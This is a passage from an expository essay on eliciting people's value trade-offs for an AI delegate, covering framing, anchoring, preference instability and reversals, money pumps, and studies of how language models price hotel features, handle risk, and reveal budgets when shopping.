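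*Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (Sher and McKenzie, 2006) treats logically equivalent descriptions as interchangeable only if a listener can learn nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the example of ground beef, which people rate more highly when it is labelled "75% lean" than when it is labelled "25% fat". One explanation is that "lean" has pleasant associations. Another is that buyers take "75% lean" as a hint that beef is usually less lean, which is a reasonable conclusion given how people normally talk.

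Suppose Ana's delegate says a plan "protects 1,000 of the region's 5,000 hectares". She may infer that none of the region is protected now. If the delegate says the plan "leaves 4,000 hectares open to logging", she may infer that those hectares are losing protection. To prevent these inferences, the delegate can state the present situation and describe both parts of the outcome each time. If her answer still depends on the wording, the delegate should show her the two versions side by side and ask which answer she stands by.

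### Wording and order in valuation surveys

Choice experiments also require decisions about wording. The North Sea study described the seabed as an area restored and coastal jobs as a share lost, but it could have described the same job figures as a share kept. If people give losses more weight than gains, this choice affects the estimated rate at which they trade one for the other. Suppose that losses count twice as much as gains for Ana, and that her rate is 400 households per 1,000 hectares when the cards describe both as gains. Cards that describe forest as "lost to logging" but households as "helped" would give a rate of 800. If the cards describe both as losses, the rate returns to 400, provided that the doubling applies equally to both. The wording should therefore match across the two causes, and also match the deal, since people ask more to give something up than they would pay to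 get it.

*Beyond current guidelines* (2020) tested several such features in a survey about managing Austria's federal forests. Stated WTP depended on the response scale, on whether people received information from third parties, on which scenarios the survey combined, and on loss aversion. Not all of these effects are mistakes, since information from a third party may give people a good reason to change their answer. It is hard to see how a different response scale could give them one.

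Question order can also matter, as it did for the rescue equipment in Kahneman and Knetsch's telephone survey. Researchers usually give different people different orders so that the effects roughly cancel in the average, but Ana's delegate has to vary the order for one person.

Suppose that she always overstates whichever cause comes first. With forest first, she states $60 for 100 hectares and $40 for helping 50 households, which gives a rate of 0.75 households per hectare. A week later, with households first, she states $40 and $60, which gives 0.33. If the order inflates both causes by the same factor m, one estimate is m times her true rate and the other is her true rate divided by m. Multiplying them removes m, so the best estimate is

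√(0.75 × 0.33) = 0.5 households per hectare.

An ordinary average would give 0.54. The correction fails if she overstates forest when it comes first by more than she overstates households when they come first, so a large gap between the two orders is itself a reason for caution.

### Arbitrary numbers

Anchoring is the influence of an irrelevant number on a later judgement. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec asked people whether they would buy various consumer goods at a price taken from the last two digits of their social security number, then asked for the most they would pay for each. People with higher digits tended to name higher prices. The title refers to the idea that a person's first price may be arbitrary while her other prices are consistent with it, so she still values better goods more than worse ones.

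Most later experiments found weaker effects. *Anchoring in Economics*, by Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, combined 53 studies from 24 articles and measured the correlation between the anchor and the price people then stated. The average correlation was 0.27 (95% interval 0.19 to 0.34) in a model that let the true effect differ between studies, and 0.29 in one that didn't. It was 0.21 for openly random anchors and 0.42 for anchors with some relevance to the good, such as a price someone else had supposedly paid.

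Suppose people's prices for a programme have a standard deviation of $30. Prices would then be about $6 higher with a random anchor one standard deviation higher, and about $12 higher if the anchor seemed relevant. The $12 increase may be partly reasonable, because another person's price can be evidence of quality.

The studies differed far more than chance would explain, so the average is an unreliable guide to any particular survey. The largest correlation, above 0.8, came from a field experiment on an environmental good, but Li and colleagues treat it as an extreme outlier. They also found that real financial incentives made no discernible difference, so a delegate can't count on real stakes to prevent anchoring in Ana's answers, even though they might keep her from overstating what she would pay.

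As with hypothetical bias, an anchor that inflates both of Ana's dollar values in the same proportion leaves her rate unchanged. An anchor affects the rate more directly when the delegate asks how many households she would give up for 1,000 hectares and suggests a number. This is a drawback of asking about the trade directly, but the delegate can test for it. On one day it starts at 100 households and goes up until she refuses, and on another it starts at 900 and comes down until she accepts. If she switches at 350 and then at 450, the delegate has a usable range. If she switches at 200 and then at 800, her answer probably depends mostly on the starting number.

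### The same kidney patients for two weeks

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested whether people answer the same question the same way on different days. They showed people pairs of imaginary patients and asked which one should receive the only available kidney. Participants saw 60 pairs per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients switched between left and right and their features reordered to make the pairs harder to recognise.

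The researchers recruited 30 people for Study One and 82 for Study Two. Participants in Study One compared patients by the decades of life they would gain, their child dependents, their past drinking and their serious crimes. Those in Study Two compared patients by years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, ability to work and obesity, and they saw each repeated pair twice per session. Many participants dropped out, so the results come from the 19 people in Study One and 52 in Study Two who answered at least half of the questions.

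Stability is the share of times a person gave their most common answer to a pair. Someone who picked the same patient eight times out of ten scores 80%, and the lowest possible score is 50%.

| Repeated pairs | Average stability |
|---|---|
| Study One, three uncontroversial pairs | about 99% |
| Study One, the one pair that really divided people | 89.7% |
| Study Two, three uncontroversial pairs | 99.0% to 99.6% |
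| Study Two, three controversial pairs | 85.8% to 87.9% |

Boerstler and colleagues report instability of 10–18% on controversial pairs in one place and 10–15% in another. In their table, instability was 10–14% on the four pairs on which people really disagreed. Stability also varied widely between people, from 50% to 100% on the controversial pairs in Study Two, and only five of the 52 participants were perfectly stable on all six repeated pairs.

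These figures make people look steadier than a simple comparison of two sessions would. If someone is 86% stable, the chance that two of her answers differ is 2 × 0.86 × 0.14, or about 24%. Because some people are much steadier than others, the average chance in Study Two was closer to 20%. That is similar to the 23% of people who changed their answer when Clayton and colleagues repeated a card in the same sitting of their political surveys.

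Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason people changed their answers. In Study Two, people took longer when they departed from their usual choice. For one pair, they took 13.7 seconds on average instead of 9.1. Their answers were also less stable when the two patients had similar scores, based on weights the researchers estimated from all the participants' choices (the correlation between stability and the difference in scores was 0.43).

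Unstable answers on close calls are a problem for anyone estimating an exchange rate, because close calls are also the most informative questions. If Ana's rate is 400 households per 1,000 hectares, she will always refuse to give up 1,000 hectares for 10 households, but she may answer a question about 380 households differently tomorrow. A mistake on that question matters little to her, since she barely prefers one option to the other. It would still matter to the households, just as Boerstler and colleagues point out that such mistakes matter to the kidney patients.

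The researchers also fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Predictions from two sessions with the same person matched for about 80% of pairs. Some disagreement is inevitable when a model is fitted to only 60 answers, so the researchers ran the same procedure on artificial answers that always followed a fixed rule, and those predictions matched for about 88% of pairs. Predictions from models of different people matched for about 74% of pairs, only about six percentage points less than for the same person.

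Boerstler and colleagues take the shortfall from 88% to 80% as evidence that people changed how they decided from one session to the next. They may be right, but someone who kept the same rule and sometimes made mistakes in applying it would also produce models that disagree more than those of someone who applied it perfectly. The samples were small and mostly American, and the answers had no consequences. People who stay for two weeks of questions are also probably more conscientious than most, so the study may understate how often people change their answers.

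The monetary values people state can be less stable over longer periods. In Chapman and colleagues' surveys about lottery tickets, answers given six months apart had a correlation of only about 0.4. The Spanish oil-spill survey compared averages from two years, which can't reveal this instability because increases in some people's values may cancel out decreases in others'.

### Errors that cancel in a group but not in one person

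Suppose each donor's stated rate is her own rate plus a random error, and the errors have a standard deviation of 200 households per 1,000 hectares. The average of n independent errors has a standard deviation of 200 ÷ √n, so in a survey of 400 donors the errors shift the average rate by only about 200 ÷ 20 = 10 households. If Ana answers once, her stated rate is typically off by about 200. Averaging four answers given on different days would reduce that to about 100, and she would have to answer 400 times to match the precision of the group average. Averaging her answers works only if she forgets the earlier ones, because otherwise she may repeat the first error.

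The correlation between repeated answers indicates how serious the problem is. If people's own rates don't change and the errors are independent, then

correlation = (variance of people's own rates) ÷ (variance of their own rates + variance of the errors).

A correlation of 0.4 is typical of the lottery tickets after six months. At that level, error makes up 60% of the variation between people's single answers. Averaging four answers from each person would raise the correlation to about 0.73. Some of what this formula counts as error may be real change, because people can change their minds in six months.

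When a question has two options, the delegate can ask it several times and use the majority answer. If Ana gives her usual answer 86% of the time, the majority of five answers will match it about 98% of the time. If she is close to indifferent and gives it only 60% of the time, the majority of five will match it just 68% of the time. The delegate should probably treat such a case as a tie rather than keep asking.

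Averaging more answers doesn't remove bias from framing or anchoring. If the wording adds 50 households to everybody's answer, the average across 400 donors is still 50 too high, and so is the average of Ana's next 400 answers. Repeating a question reduces only random error, so the delegate has to reword it to find this kind of bias.

### Noise, learning and changed values

So far the calculations have treated Ana's rate as fixed. She may instead be working out what she thinks, or she may come to care less about forest than she used to. Here are three invented sets of answers from five sessions, in households per 1,000 hectares:

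| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 400 | 520 | 310 | 450 | 380 | 412 |
| Learning | 900 | 650 | 450 | 410 | 400 | 562 |
| Changed values | 410 | 390 | 400 | 210 | 200 | 322 |

If her answers are only noisy, the average is the best estimate, and using only the latest answer would discard most of the information. If she is learning, the average gives too much weight to answers she gave before she had thought about the question. If her values changed after the third session, the average of 322 describes neither her old view nor her new one.

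In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) looked for such patterns in a larger kidney study, with 404 people who gave valid answers in three to five sessions. On average, people changed their answers to the repeated pairs 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair. Some people relied increasingly on the features they cared about most. Others kept using many features in much the same way but still answered inconsistently. A third group kept changing how much weight they gave each feature, and models trained on their answers made the most mistakes. These models' error rate was 16 percentage points higher than that of models trained on the steadiest people's answers, and in most comparisons it grew as the training answers got older.

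Even with this much data, the reasons were hard to identify. Someone who uses fewer features each time may have discovered what matters to her, or she may be tired and taking a shortcut. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right for an individual, and that researchers also need to ask people for their reasons. The distinction matters because the usual technical remedies conflict. Giving more weight to recent answers suits a person whose values have changed, but if they haven't, methods designed to withstand noise are more suitable.

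Repeating questions can still narrow down the possible reasons for a changed answer, especially if the delegate asks some of them twice in one session. If Ana contradicts herself as often within a session as between sessions, noise is enough to explain the changes. If she is consistent within each session but not from one to the next, something changed in between, which could be her mood, her circumstances or her values. A shift that lasts for several sessions is unlikely to be due to mood. If her answers drift in one direction and then settle, she was probably learning. But if she also began to answer faster and ignore more of each card, she may just be tired.

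The delegate should first repeat the question without comment, because saying that it wants to check an answer may suggest to Ana that the answer was wrong. It then has to show her the conflicting answers and ask about them. She may say that she misread a number, that she has since read about the families the fund supports, or that the two options seem about equally good to her.

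## When choices and prices disagree: preference reversals

Ana can state a preference by choosing between two programmes or by putting a price on each. If both answers come from the same preference, she should choose the programme she prices higher. A preference reversal occurs when someone chooses A over B but puts a higher price on B. If Ana does this, her delegate will get one exchange rate from her choices and another from her prices.

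### Two bets worth the same

The classic experiment uses two bets. The safe bet has a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot has a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Their average payoffs are almost equal, at $3.95 and $3.94. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, predicted that people would look mostly at the chances when choosing a bet and mostly at the amounts when pricing one.

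They asked 173 students to choose between the bets in pairs like this one. About an hour later, the students named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. The table shows how the answers for six pairs split.

| | Priced the safe bet higher | Priced the long shot higher |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

The students chose the safe bet about half the time, but in most of those cases they put a higher price on the long shot. Of the 173 students, 127 did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safe bet. The students reported equally strong preferences whether or not their prices later contradicted their choices, so the reversals weren't simply due to indifference.

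No money was at stake in that experiment, so Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated it with 14 students who played the bets on a roulette wheel and kept their winnings. Each student saw every pair three times and was reminded of their earlier answers before the third. Six still reversed every time they had chosen the safe bet, and five sometimes did.

Lichtenstein and Slovic also tested whether random mistakes could explain the results. They supposed that a share p of students truly preferred the safe bet, and that students made mistakes at one fixed rate when choosing and another when pricing. Under that model, the first experiment's results imply that p × (1 − p) is 0.295. But this product cannot exceed 0.25, so no value of p fits.

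Slovic describes a later study that found an equally strong effect among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. For one pair of bets, 88% of all players set a higher price on the long shot, and so did 87% of those who had chosen the safe bet. A player's choice therefore barely predicted which bet they had priced higher.

### Economists try to make it disappear

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott designed the experiments in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) to discredit this work as it applied to economics. They listed 13 objections and possible flaws, including that people might behave oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. They offered stronger incentives, let people say they were indifferent, and tested whether people were bargaining when they named a price, but reversals remained common.

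Slovic describes two stronger attempts to eliminate reversals. One team raised the payoffs, and another researcher put the money on the desk in front of each participant. Reversals became somewhat less common in the second study, but a substantial number remained. They also persisted when people could trade the bets in an experimental market. Two later studies eliminated them in markets where people made the same decisions repeatedly, saw the results and paid heavily for inconsistency.

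### The long shot's price is too high

A reversal can arise in two ways. People's choices may be circular, so that they prefer the safe bet to the long shot, the long shot to some sum of money, and that sum to the safe bet. Or their prices may not match their choices. For example, someone who says she would sell the long shot for $6, but takes $5 when offered a choice between $5 and the bet, has overpriced the bet.

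In 1990 Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman separated these causes by also having people choose between bets and sums of money. Between 40% and 50% of responses were reversals. Only a tenth of the reversals involved circular choices, while nearly two thirds came from overpricing the long shot.

Their explanation, compatibility, is that people give a feature more weight when it is in the same units as the answer. A person pricing a bet starts from the amount she could win, because it is already in dollars, and doesn't reduce it enough to allow for the odds. If so, there should be fewer reversals when the prizes aren't money. In one experiment, the rate fell from 41% with cash prizes to 24% with prizes such as a week of free films or a dinner for two.

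Compatibility should also matter when there is no risk. When people chose between $1,600 in a year and a half and $2,500 in five years, 74% took the earlier payment. When they stated the smallest immediate sum they would accept in exchange for each, 75% named a higher sum for the later one.

Li and Loomes (2022), in *Revisiting the diagnosis of intertemporal preference reversals*, found similar levels of reversal for delayed payments, even after allowing for people's imprecise answers. But they dispute the diagnosis, because they found many circular choices and found that people overpriced both payments compared with the values implied by their choices. Circular choices are a bigger problem for a delegate, because it couldn't avoid them by ignoring prices and relying on choices alone.

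If compatibility affects trades between causes, Ana's answer will depend on which cause's units she answers in. Suppose her rate is 400 households per 1,000 hectares, and she gives a cause 25% too much weight when she answers in that cause's units. If the delegate asks how many households are worth 1,000 hectares, she will say 320. If it asks how many hectares are worth 400 households, she will say 800, which implies a rate of 500 households per 1,000 hectares. The delegate should ask both questions and treat the two rates as a range.

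### Lives against cost

Another effect appears when one feature of the options seems more important than the other. In early experiments by Slovic, people adjusted pairs of options, such as typists who differed in speed and accuracy, until the two seemed equally good. When they later chose between the matched options, they tended to pick the one that was better on the more important feature, rather than splitting evenly. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, developed this into the prominence effect, in which the more important feature gets more weight in choosing than in matching.

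Suppose an official is comparing two road-safety programmes. The larger one would save 100 lives for $50 million and the smaller one 40 lives for $10 million. An analyst hides the larger programme's cost and asks her what cost would make the two equally good. She says $34 million, which means she would pay an extra $24 million to save 60 more lives, or $400,000 per life. The larger programme costs $40 million more than the smaller one, or about $667,000 per extra life, so she should prefer the smaller one.

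But if the analyst asks which programme she wants, she may pick the larger one, because she can easily defend that choice by saying that lives matter more than money. Her choice implies that a life is worth at least $667,000, while her matching answer implied $400,000. Similarly, if Ana thinks that forest matters more than poverty relief, her choices will give a higher rate for forest than her answers to "how many households would make up for this?"

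Irwin, Slovic and colleagues (1993), in *Preference reversals and the measurement of environmental values*, found a reversal of this kind between cleaner air and better consumer goods. People tended to say they would pay more for the goods, such as cameras and video recorders, but to pick cleaner air when choosing directly between the two. Both effects may have contributed, since air quality seems more important and people are used to thinking of cameras in dollars. A government could therefore change which improvement ranks higher by changing the question. The problem may be smaller for Ana, because neither of her causes is something people buy in shops.

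### One at a time or side by side

The psychologist Christopher Hsee studied reversals between joint evaluation, in which people see the options together, and separate evaluation, in which they see only one. He proposed that some features are hard to judge without a comparison, so they have little influence when an option appears alone.

Suppose Ana sees, on its own, a programme that would protect 3,000 hectares of forest but whose managers have missed two deadlines. She may not know whether 3,000 hectares is a lot, but she knows that missing deadlines is bad, so she names a low price. Another programme would protect 1,000 hectares and has a perfect record, so she prices it higher. When she sees the two together, she can easily tell that the first would protect three times as much forest, and she may choose it.

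One of Lichtenstein and Slovic's students explained his own reversal in much the same way. He had picked the safe bet because it was more certain to win him something, but he saw the long shot differently when he had nothing to compare it with. Judging each option separately may also help explain why shoppers gave similar prices for saving 2,000 and 200,000 birds.

Ana's delegate will usually have to compare a proposal with the present plan, so it should show her the two side by side, including the features that are hard to judge in isolation.

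### How noise can look like a reversal

People make random errors both when they choose and when they price, and the errors may be larger in one task than in the other. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual evidence from these experiments therefore doesn't establish that people have no stable preference for a survey to measure, which is what psychologists usually concluded.

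Suppose 100 people all slightly prefer the long shot, and their preferences never change. They find the choice difficult and pick the safe bet by mistake 45% of the time. They are more careful with prices and put the two bets in the wrong order only 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, about 40 people (45% × 90%) will choose the safe bet and price the long shot higher, while five or six (55% × 10%) will do the opposite. These shares are close to the 42.5% and 3.1% in the first experiment.

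Random errors that are equally likely to go in either direction can't explain why a person chooses the safe bet most of the time but prices the long shot higher most of the time. O'Donoghue and colleagues show that the same limit applies to a group whose preferences are spread symmetrically and are unrelated to the errors. In such a group, the share choosing the safe bet and the share pricing it higher must both be above 50% or both be below it.

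They applied this test to 323 experiments from the earlier literature and 424 from two recent papers. In 72% of the first set and 80% of the second, more people chose the safer option than their prices implied, as the older studies had found. But the share who chose the safer option and the share who priced it higher were clearly on opposite sides of 50% in only 20% of the first set and 12% of the second. The other 80% and 88% of experiments were consistent with stable preferences.

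Even Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment passes. Students priced the safe bet higher in only about 12% of answers and chose it in 51%, which is too close to half to count as a clear majority. Lichtenstein and Slovic's own check for random mistakes was stricter because it used how each student's choices and prices went together. But it also assumed that students made mistakes at the same rate however close the decision was, an assumption O'Donoghue and colleagues drop.

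The recent papers had collected choices and prices from the same people, which allowed a more sensitive test. O'Donoghue and colleagues divided these data into 84 groupings. In each grouping, people priced a lottery once and chose between it and several alternatives. Their prices gave one estimate of the lottery's average value to them, and their choices gave another. The two estimates differed significantly in 77% or 82% of the groupings, depending on the statistical method.

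How can most experiments be consistent with stable preferences when most groupings are not? The first test can detect a difference only if the experimenter happens to offer a sum between the two values. Suppose that people value a lottery at $20 on average when they choose and at $26 when they price it, so their preferences really do depend on the task. Suppose also that choices vary twice as much as prices, which is roughly what O'Donoghue and colleagues estimated. With bell-shaped distributions, three experiments would give these results:

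| Sure sum on offer | Share choosing the sum over the lottery | Share pricing the lottery below the sum |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 31% | 5% |
| $23 | 56% | 38% |
| $40 | 84% | 92% |

At $10 both shares are below 50%, and at $40 both are above it, so these experiments pass despite the $6 difference. Only the $23 experiment has shares on opposite sides of 50%. But if it has 100 participants, about the average in the older literature, 56% is too close to 50% to be a clear majority. The more sensitive test pools all three experiments and estimates the $20 and $26 directly. So passing the first test shows only that an experiment doesn't rule out stable preferences.

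The differences also had no consistent direction. Choices were more cautious than prices in about half of the groupings and less cautious in the rest. Choices tended to be more cautious when people compared a sure sum with a lottery with two possible outcomes, and less cautious when the lottery had three. A delegate therefore can't correct for the difference by adding a fixed percentage to every price.

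The more sensitive test assumes that preferences and errors follow bell curves. The prices in these data were lopsided, so some of the rejections may reflect a wrong assumption rather than unstable preferences. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, give a similar warning about average prices in their study of a different puzzle about risk. They show that under some common assumptions about error, people who follow standard theory could produce almost any pattern of averages. They prefer to look at which option a person chooses more than half the time.

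### Constructed or discovered?

According to Slovic, people often construct their preferences while they answer. Plott came to argue instead that people have consistent preferences but need practice, feedback and good incentives to discover them.

O'Donoghue and colleagues weaken the usual argument that preferences are constructed, since a reversal alone doesn't show that someone lacks a stable preference. But other evidence for construction is harder to explain by random error. When Lichtenstein and Slovic varied their bets across 49 pairs, the amounts people could lose affected only their choices, and the amounts they could win affected only their prices. If both tasks measured the same preference with some error, each amount should have affected both. Collins and James (2015) combine the two explanations for reversals, proposing that people respond differently to each task and also make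 random errors.

The best evidence that people discover their preferences comes from the markets in which reversals disappeared. But a person who loses money whenever she is inconsistent may learn to make her prices match her choices without finding out what she wants. A better test would be to train people in different ways and see whether they end up with the same preferences. If they do, they probably discovered those preferences, but if their final answers depend on the training, it helped create them.

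Ana will probably never get this kind of practice, because she won't make hundreds of trades between forest and poverty relief and live with the results. Gregory and colleagues argue that survey designers should act as architects who help people build a defensible value, rather than archaeologists who uncover an existing one. On their view, the delegate should help Ana think about what each cause achieves before asking for a rate, while on Plott's view it should let her practise. It can do both, and if she still gives different rates for the same trade, it shouldn't treat any of them as precise.

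### How inconsistent rates lose money

Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed one student who chose the safe bet over the long shot three times. His final prices were 400 points for the safe bet and 550 for the long shot. An experimenter who owns both bets could exploit him in three steps:

1. The student buys the long shot for 550 points, because he has said that it is worth that much.
2. He swaps it for the safe bet, which he prefers.
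3. He sells the safe bet back for 400 points.

The experimenter has both bets again and the student has lost 150 points, although he agreed to every step. Economists call this a money pump. The pump works only if he would buy at the price he named as a seller, which many people would not do. Lichtenstein and Slovic explained the pump to some of the students to persuade them to change their answers. Of the 11 they interviewed, six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion, three changed only after hearing about the pump, and two refused to change anything.

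Software that applies contradictory rates may trade in circles without detecting it. Suppose Ana's choices between packages imply that 100 hectares are worth 80 households, but her prices, $40 for 100 hectares and $1 per household, imply that they are worth only 40. Her delegate uses the first rate when another donor offers a choice between packages and the second when the offer is in dollars. The fund starts with 1,000 hectares and 500 households.

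| Offer | Why the delegate accepts | Hectares | Households |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1,000 | 500 |
| Gain 100 hectares for 75 households | Her choices value them at 80 | 1,100 | 425 |
| Give up 100 hectares, worth $40, for 45 households, worth $45 | Her prices value the hectares at only $40 | 1,000 | 470 |

The fund has the same amount of forest as before but helps 30 fewer households. After ten rounds, it would help only 200 households. Ana loses whether or not either rate is right.

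The usual gap between buying and selling prices, where the selling price is higher, doesn't have this effect. If a delegate would give up 40 households to gain 100 hectares but want 80 households to give up the hectares, nobody can lead it around this circle of trades. The loss occurs only if the delegate gives up more households for the hectares than it later accepts for them. Until Ana resolves the contradiction, her delegate can protect her by using the lower rate whenever it gains forest and the higher rate whenever it gives forest up.

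The delegate can find the contradiction before it negotiates by checking whether her rates agree:

(households per hectare, from choices) × (dollars per household) ÷ (dollars per hectare) = 1.

Here the result is 0.8 × 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2, so the value of forest implied by her choices is twice the value implied by her prices. With more than two causes, the delegate should check every sequence of trades that returns to its starting point.

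A result of 2 could still come from random error, so the delegate should next offer her a trade between the two rates, such as 100 hectares or 60 households. Her prices predict that she will take the households, while her choices predict the forest. The delegate can ask ten slightly different versions of this question on different days. If she were indifferent and her answers were independent, there would be only about a 1% chance of her picking the forest nine or more times.

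That result would confirm that her choices and prices disagree. It wouldn't show that her choices are right, because the new questions are also choices and the prominence effect may influence them in the same way. The delegate should therefore show her both trades in the circle together and ask which she would refuse. If she wouldn't give up 75 households for 100 hectares, the rate from her choices is too high. If she wouldn't give up 100 hectares for 45 households, the rate from her prices is too low. If she would refuse both, her rate is between 45 and 75.

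## What AI agents do with people's trade-offs

If Ana has settled on a rate of 400 households per 1,000 hectares, her delegate still has to use it to decide what to offer and what to refuse. It will also face trade-offs her instructions don't cover, such as how much she would give up to avoid a year's delay, and it will have to get rates for those from somewhere else.

### Cheaper questions

Shahidi and colleagues hope that AI agents will make it much easier to find out what people want. Economists have known since 1962 how to match people with jobs or schools so that no two parties would both prefer each other to their assigned matches. Few markets use the method, because everyone has to rank a long list of options. An agent could fill in the ranking for someone after reading a paragraph about her tastes. It might also infer preferences she hasn't mentioned, such as wanting to live near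 a park if she keeps picking houses close to one.

Rothschild argues in *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, a comment on their chapter, that an agent often hasn't failed when it misjudges what its principal wants. The principal may be unsure what she wants, or still making up her mind, and then the agent can be most useful by helping her work it out. He also wants researchers to compare agents with what people would have achieved on their own, not with an all-knowing ideal.

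Unclear preferences could become an excuse for any mistake an agent makes. To tell whether an agent misread the person it acts for, researchers have to know what that person told it. According to *Beyond expert users* (2026), most tests of shopping agents avoid this problem by supplying complete preferences at the start. The paper argues that agents should help people construct their preferences. Its test scores the user and the agent as a team, so an agent does badly if it leaves the user knowing too little to judge its recommendations.

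### Hotel rooms chosen for someone else

In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) tested how AI models choose for a user whose trade-offs they don't know. They told the models that the user relied on them for every decision, then asked them to choose between two hotel rooms, 240 times. The rooms differed in price, from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 a night, and in six other features. The researchers fitted a logit to each model's choices to estimate an implied price for each feature. They compared these prices with those from a 2015 study of people choosing rooms at a hotel in Hong Kong.

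| Feature (implied price in HK$) | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| Each floor higher | 8 | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| Club access | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Wine and beer in the mini bar | 325 | 304 | 165 | 226 |
| Guest smartphone | 1,287 | 377 | 128 | 164 |
| Refundable booking | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |

People would pay more for the harbour view than for club access, but all three models' choices put a much higher value on the club. Dividing one value by the other doesn't cancel the models' errors either. Club access was worth about 0.6 harbour views in people's choices, 3.2 in Gemini's, 3.7 in Llama's and 11.7 in GPT-4o's. When the researchers swapped the order of the two rooms, Gemini's ratio barely changed, but GPT-4o's fell to 4.0 and Llama's rose to 7.9. Some smaller models did even worse, including Llama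 3.2 3B, which always picked the first room.

Reusens and colleagues don't treat the human prices as correct answers. Some users might love hotel clubs, but the models had no reason to think that theirs did.

The models' prices depended heavily on how the options were worded. When the researchers cut the mention of breakfast and evening cocktails from the club's description, Llama's price for access fell from HK$1,874 to HK$864. Across both room orders, all three models' prices for access fell by roughly half. Adding a sentence about sunsets and famous people's boats nearly doubled Gemini's price for the view and more than quadrupled the other two models' prices. Some of this is reasonable, since a club that serves breakfast is worth more than one that may not. It's harder to defend paying four times as much for a view because its description is longer. Another donor could exploit this by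 describing the families in a proposal vividly and the forest in a few words.

The models also adjusted too much to small amounts of information about the user. Given three past choices in which the user took the more expensive room, they multiplied their price for club access by 6.4 (Llama), 8.5 (GPT-4o) and 10.1 (Gemini). Three choices can't support such a large change, because they don't show which features the user was paying for. In the earlier calculation for Ana, 12 choices moved a careful estimate of her rate only from 500 to 587. One past choice of a cheaper room lowered Gemini's and Llama's prices but raised most of GPT-4o's, which is the wrong direction.

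Short descriptions of the user also had extreme effects. When the user was a student travelling on a tight budget, Gemini always took the cheaper room, and the other two models did so in more than 95% of cases, though even a poor student might pay slightly more for a booking she could cancel. For a business traveller whose company was paying, Gemini's implied price for club access was HK$92,562, about 29 times the price of the most expensive room. The figure is that high mostly because price had almost no influence on Gemini's choices. This is a fair reading of the instructions, although the company would have to pay for the room.

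### Filling the gaps in a mandate

People cannot state in advance how they would settle every trade-off, so when an instruction leaves one open, the model settles it with its own default (Buchanan and Foster, 2026, *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*).

They measured one such default, the attitude to risk, by asking twelve models to choose between investments. In one example, the first option has an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and the second has 12% with 20%. A common way to score an investment is

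score = return − (k ÷ 2) × (standard deviation)²,

where a higher k means a stronger dislike of risk. The two options tie when k is about 4.7. An agent with a higher k takes the safe one and an agent with a lower k takes the risky one, even if their principals gave them identical instructions. Buchanan and Foster found that all twelve models were averse to risk, but that the strength of the aversion varied from one developer to another. A person's savings could therefore depend on which company's model she happened to use.

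The models almost always avoided options that were plainly worse, and they ranked the rest consistently. But moving an option to another place in the list, or adding a plainly worse third option, could change how strongly a model preferred one investment to another. This alters the decision only when two options are nearly equal, but bargaining often ends with a choice between such options.

Buchanan and Foster also trained one open model to have a chosen attitude to risk, and its choices then closely matched that attitude. Training can therefore replace a model's default attitude to risk, provided that somebody knows which attitude it should have instead.

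If Ana tells her delegate only that she cares about both causes and leans towards forest, it has to assume a rate for trading one off against the other. She can find out what rate it has assumed by giving it choice cards, as in the hotel study. A reasonably precise estimate takes about 340 cards, which is too many for her to answer but not too many for software. If the delegate's choices imply 900 households per 1,000 hectares, she will know before it makes an offer that it has misunderstood her.

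A verbal description of a person can also reveal to a seller how much that person would pay. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had AI agents shop for headphones on behalf of imaginary consumers. Some agents received a description of the consumer without a dollar amount, such as a consultant who travels often and wants reliable premium headphones. Others received a budget and an order to keep it secret. Another AI model then read each agent's conversation with the seller's agent and estimated the most the consumer would pay.

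With descriptions, the estimates rose by $1.00 for every extra dollar the consumer was meant to be willing to pay, and were off by $48 on average. With secret budgets, they rose by only $0.21 and were off by $92. Deleting every personal detail from the conversations lowered the $1.00 increase only to $0.93, so the information came from how the agent shopped, such as which features it asked about.

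The researchers had written each description to suggest a particular price between $50 and $500. Their results show that one model can infer the price another model associates with a type of person, but not that either model can predict what a real consultant would pay. Some consultants buy cheap headphones, so an agent that works from a description might pursue the wrong rate and also reveal it. In this experiment, at least, giving the agent a number and telling it to keep the number private was safer.

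### Advice that is coherent but too generous

A good adviser's recommendations should respond sensibly to costs and benefits. Alexander and Kling tested this with the six AI advisers in their water-quality study. The programmes differed in how much they improved the water and where. The tax ranged from $20 to $3,000 a year for five years, and the household's income was $35,000, $75,000 or $200,000. They asked each model to advise a household because this makes failures easier to interpret. An adviser that recommends paying less for more clean water has made a mistake, whereas a person who would pay less may be confused or tired.

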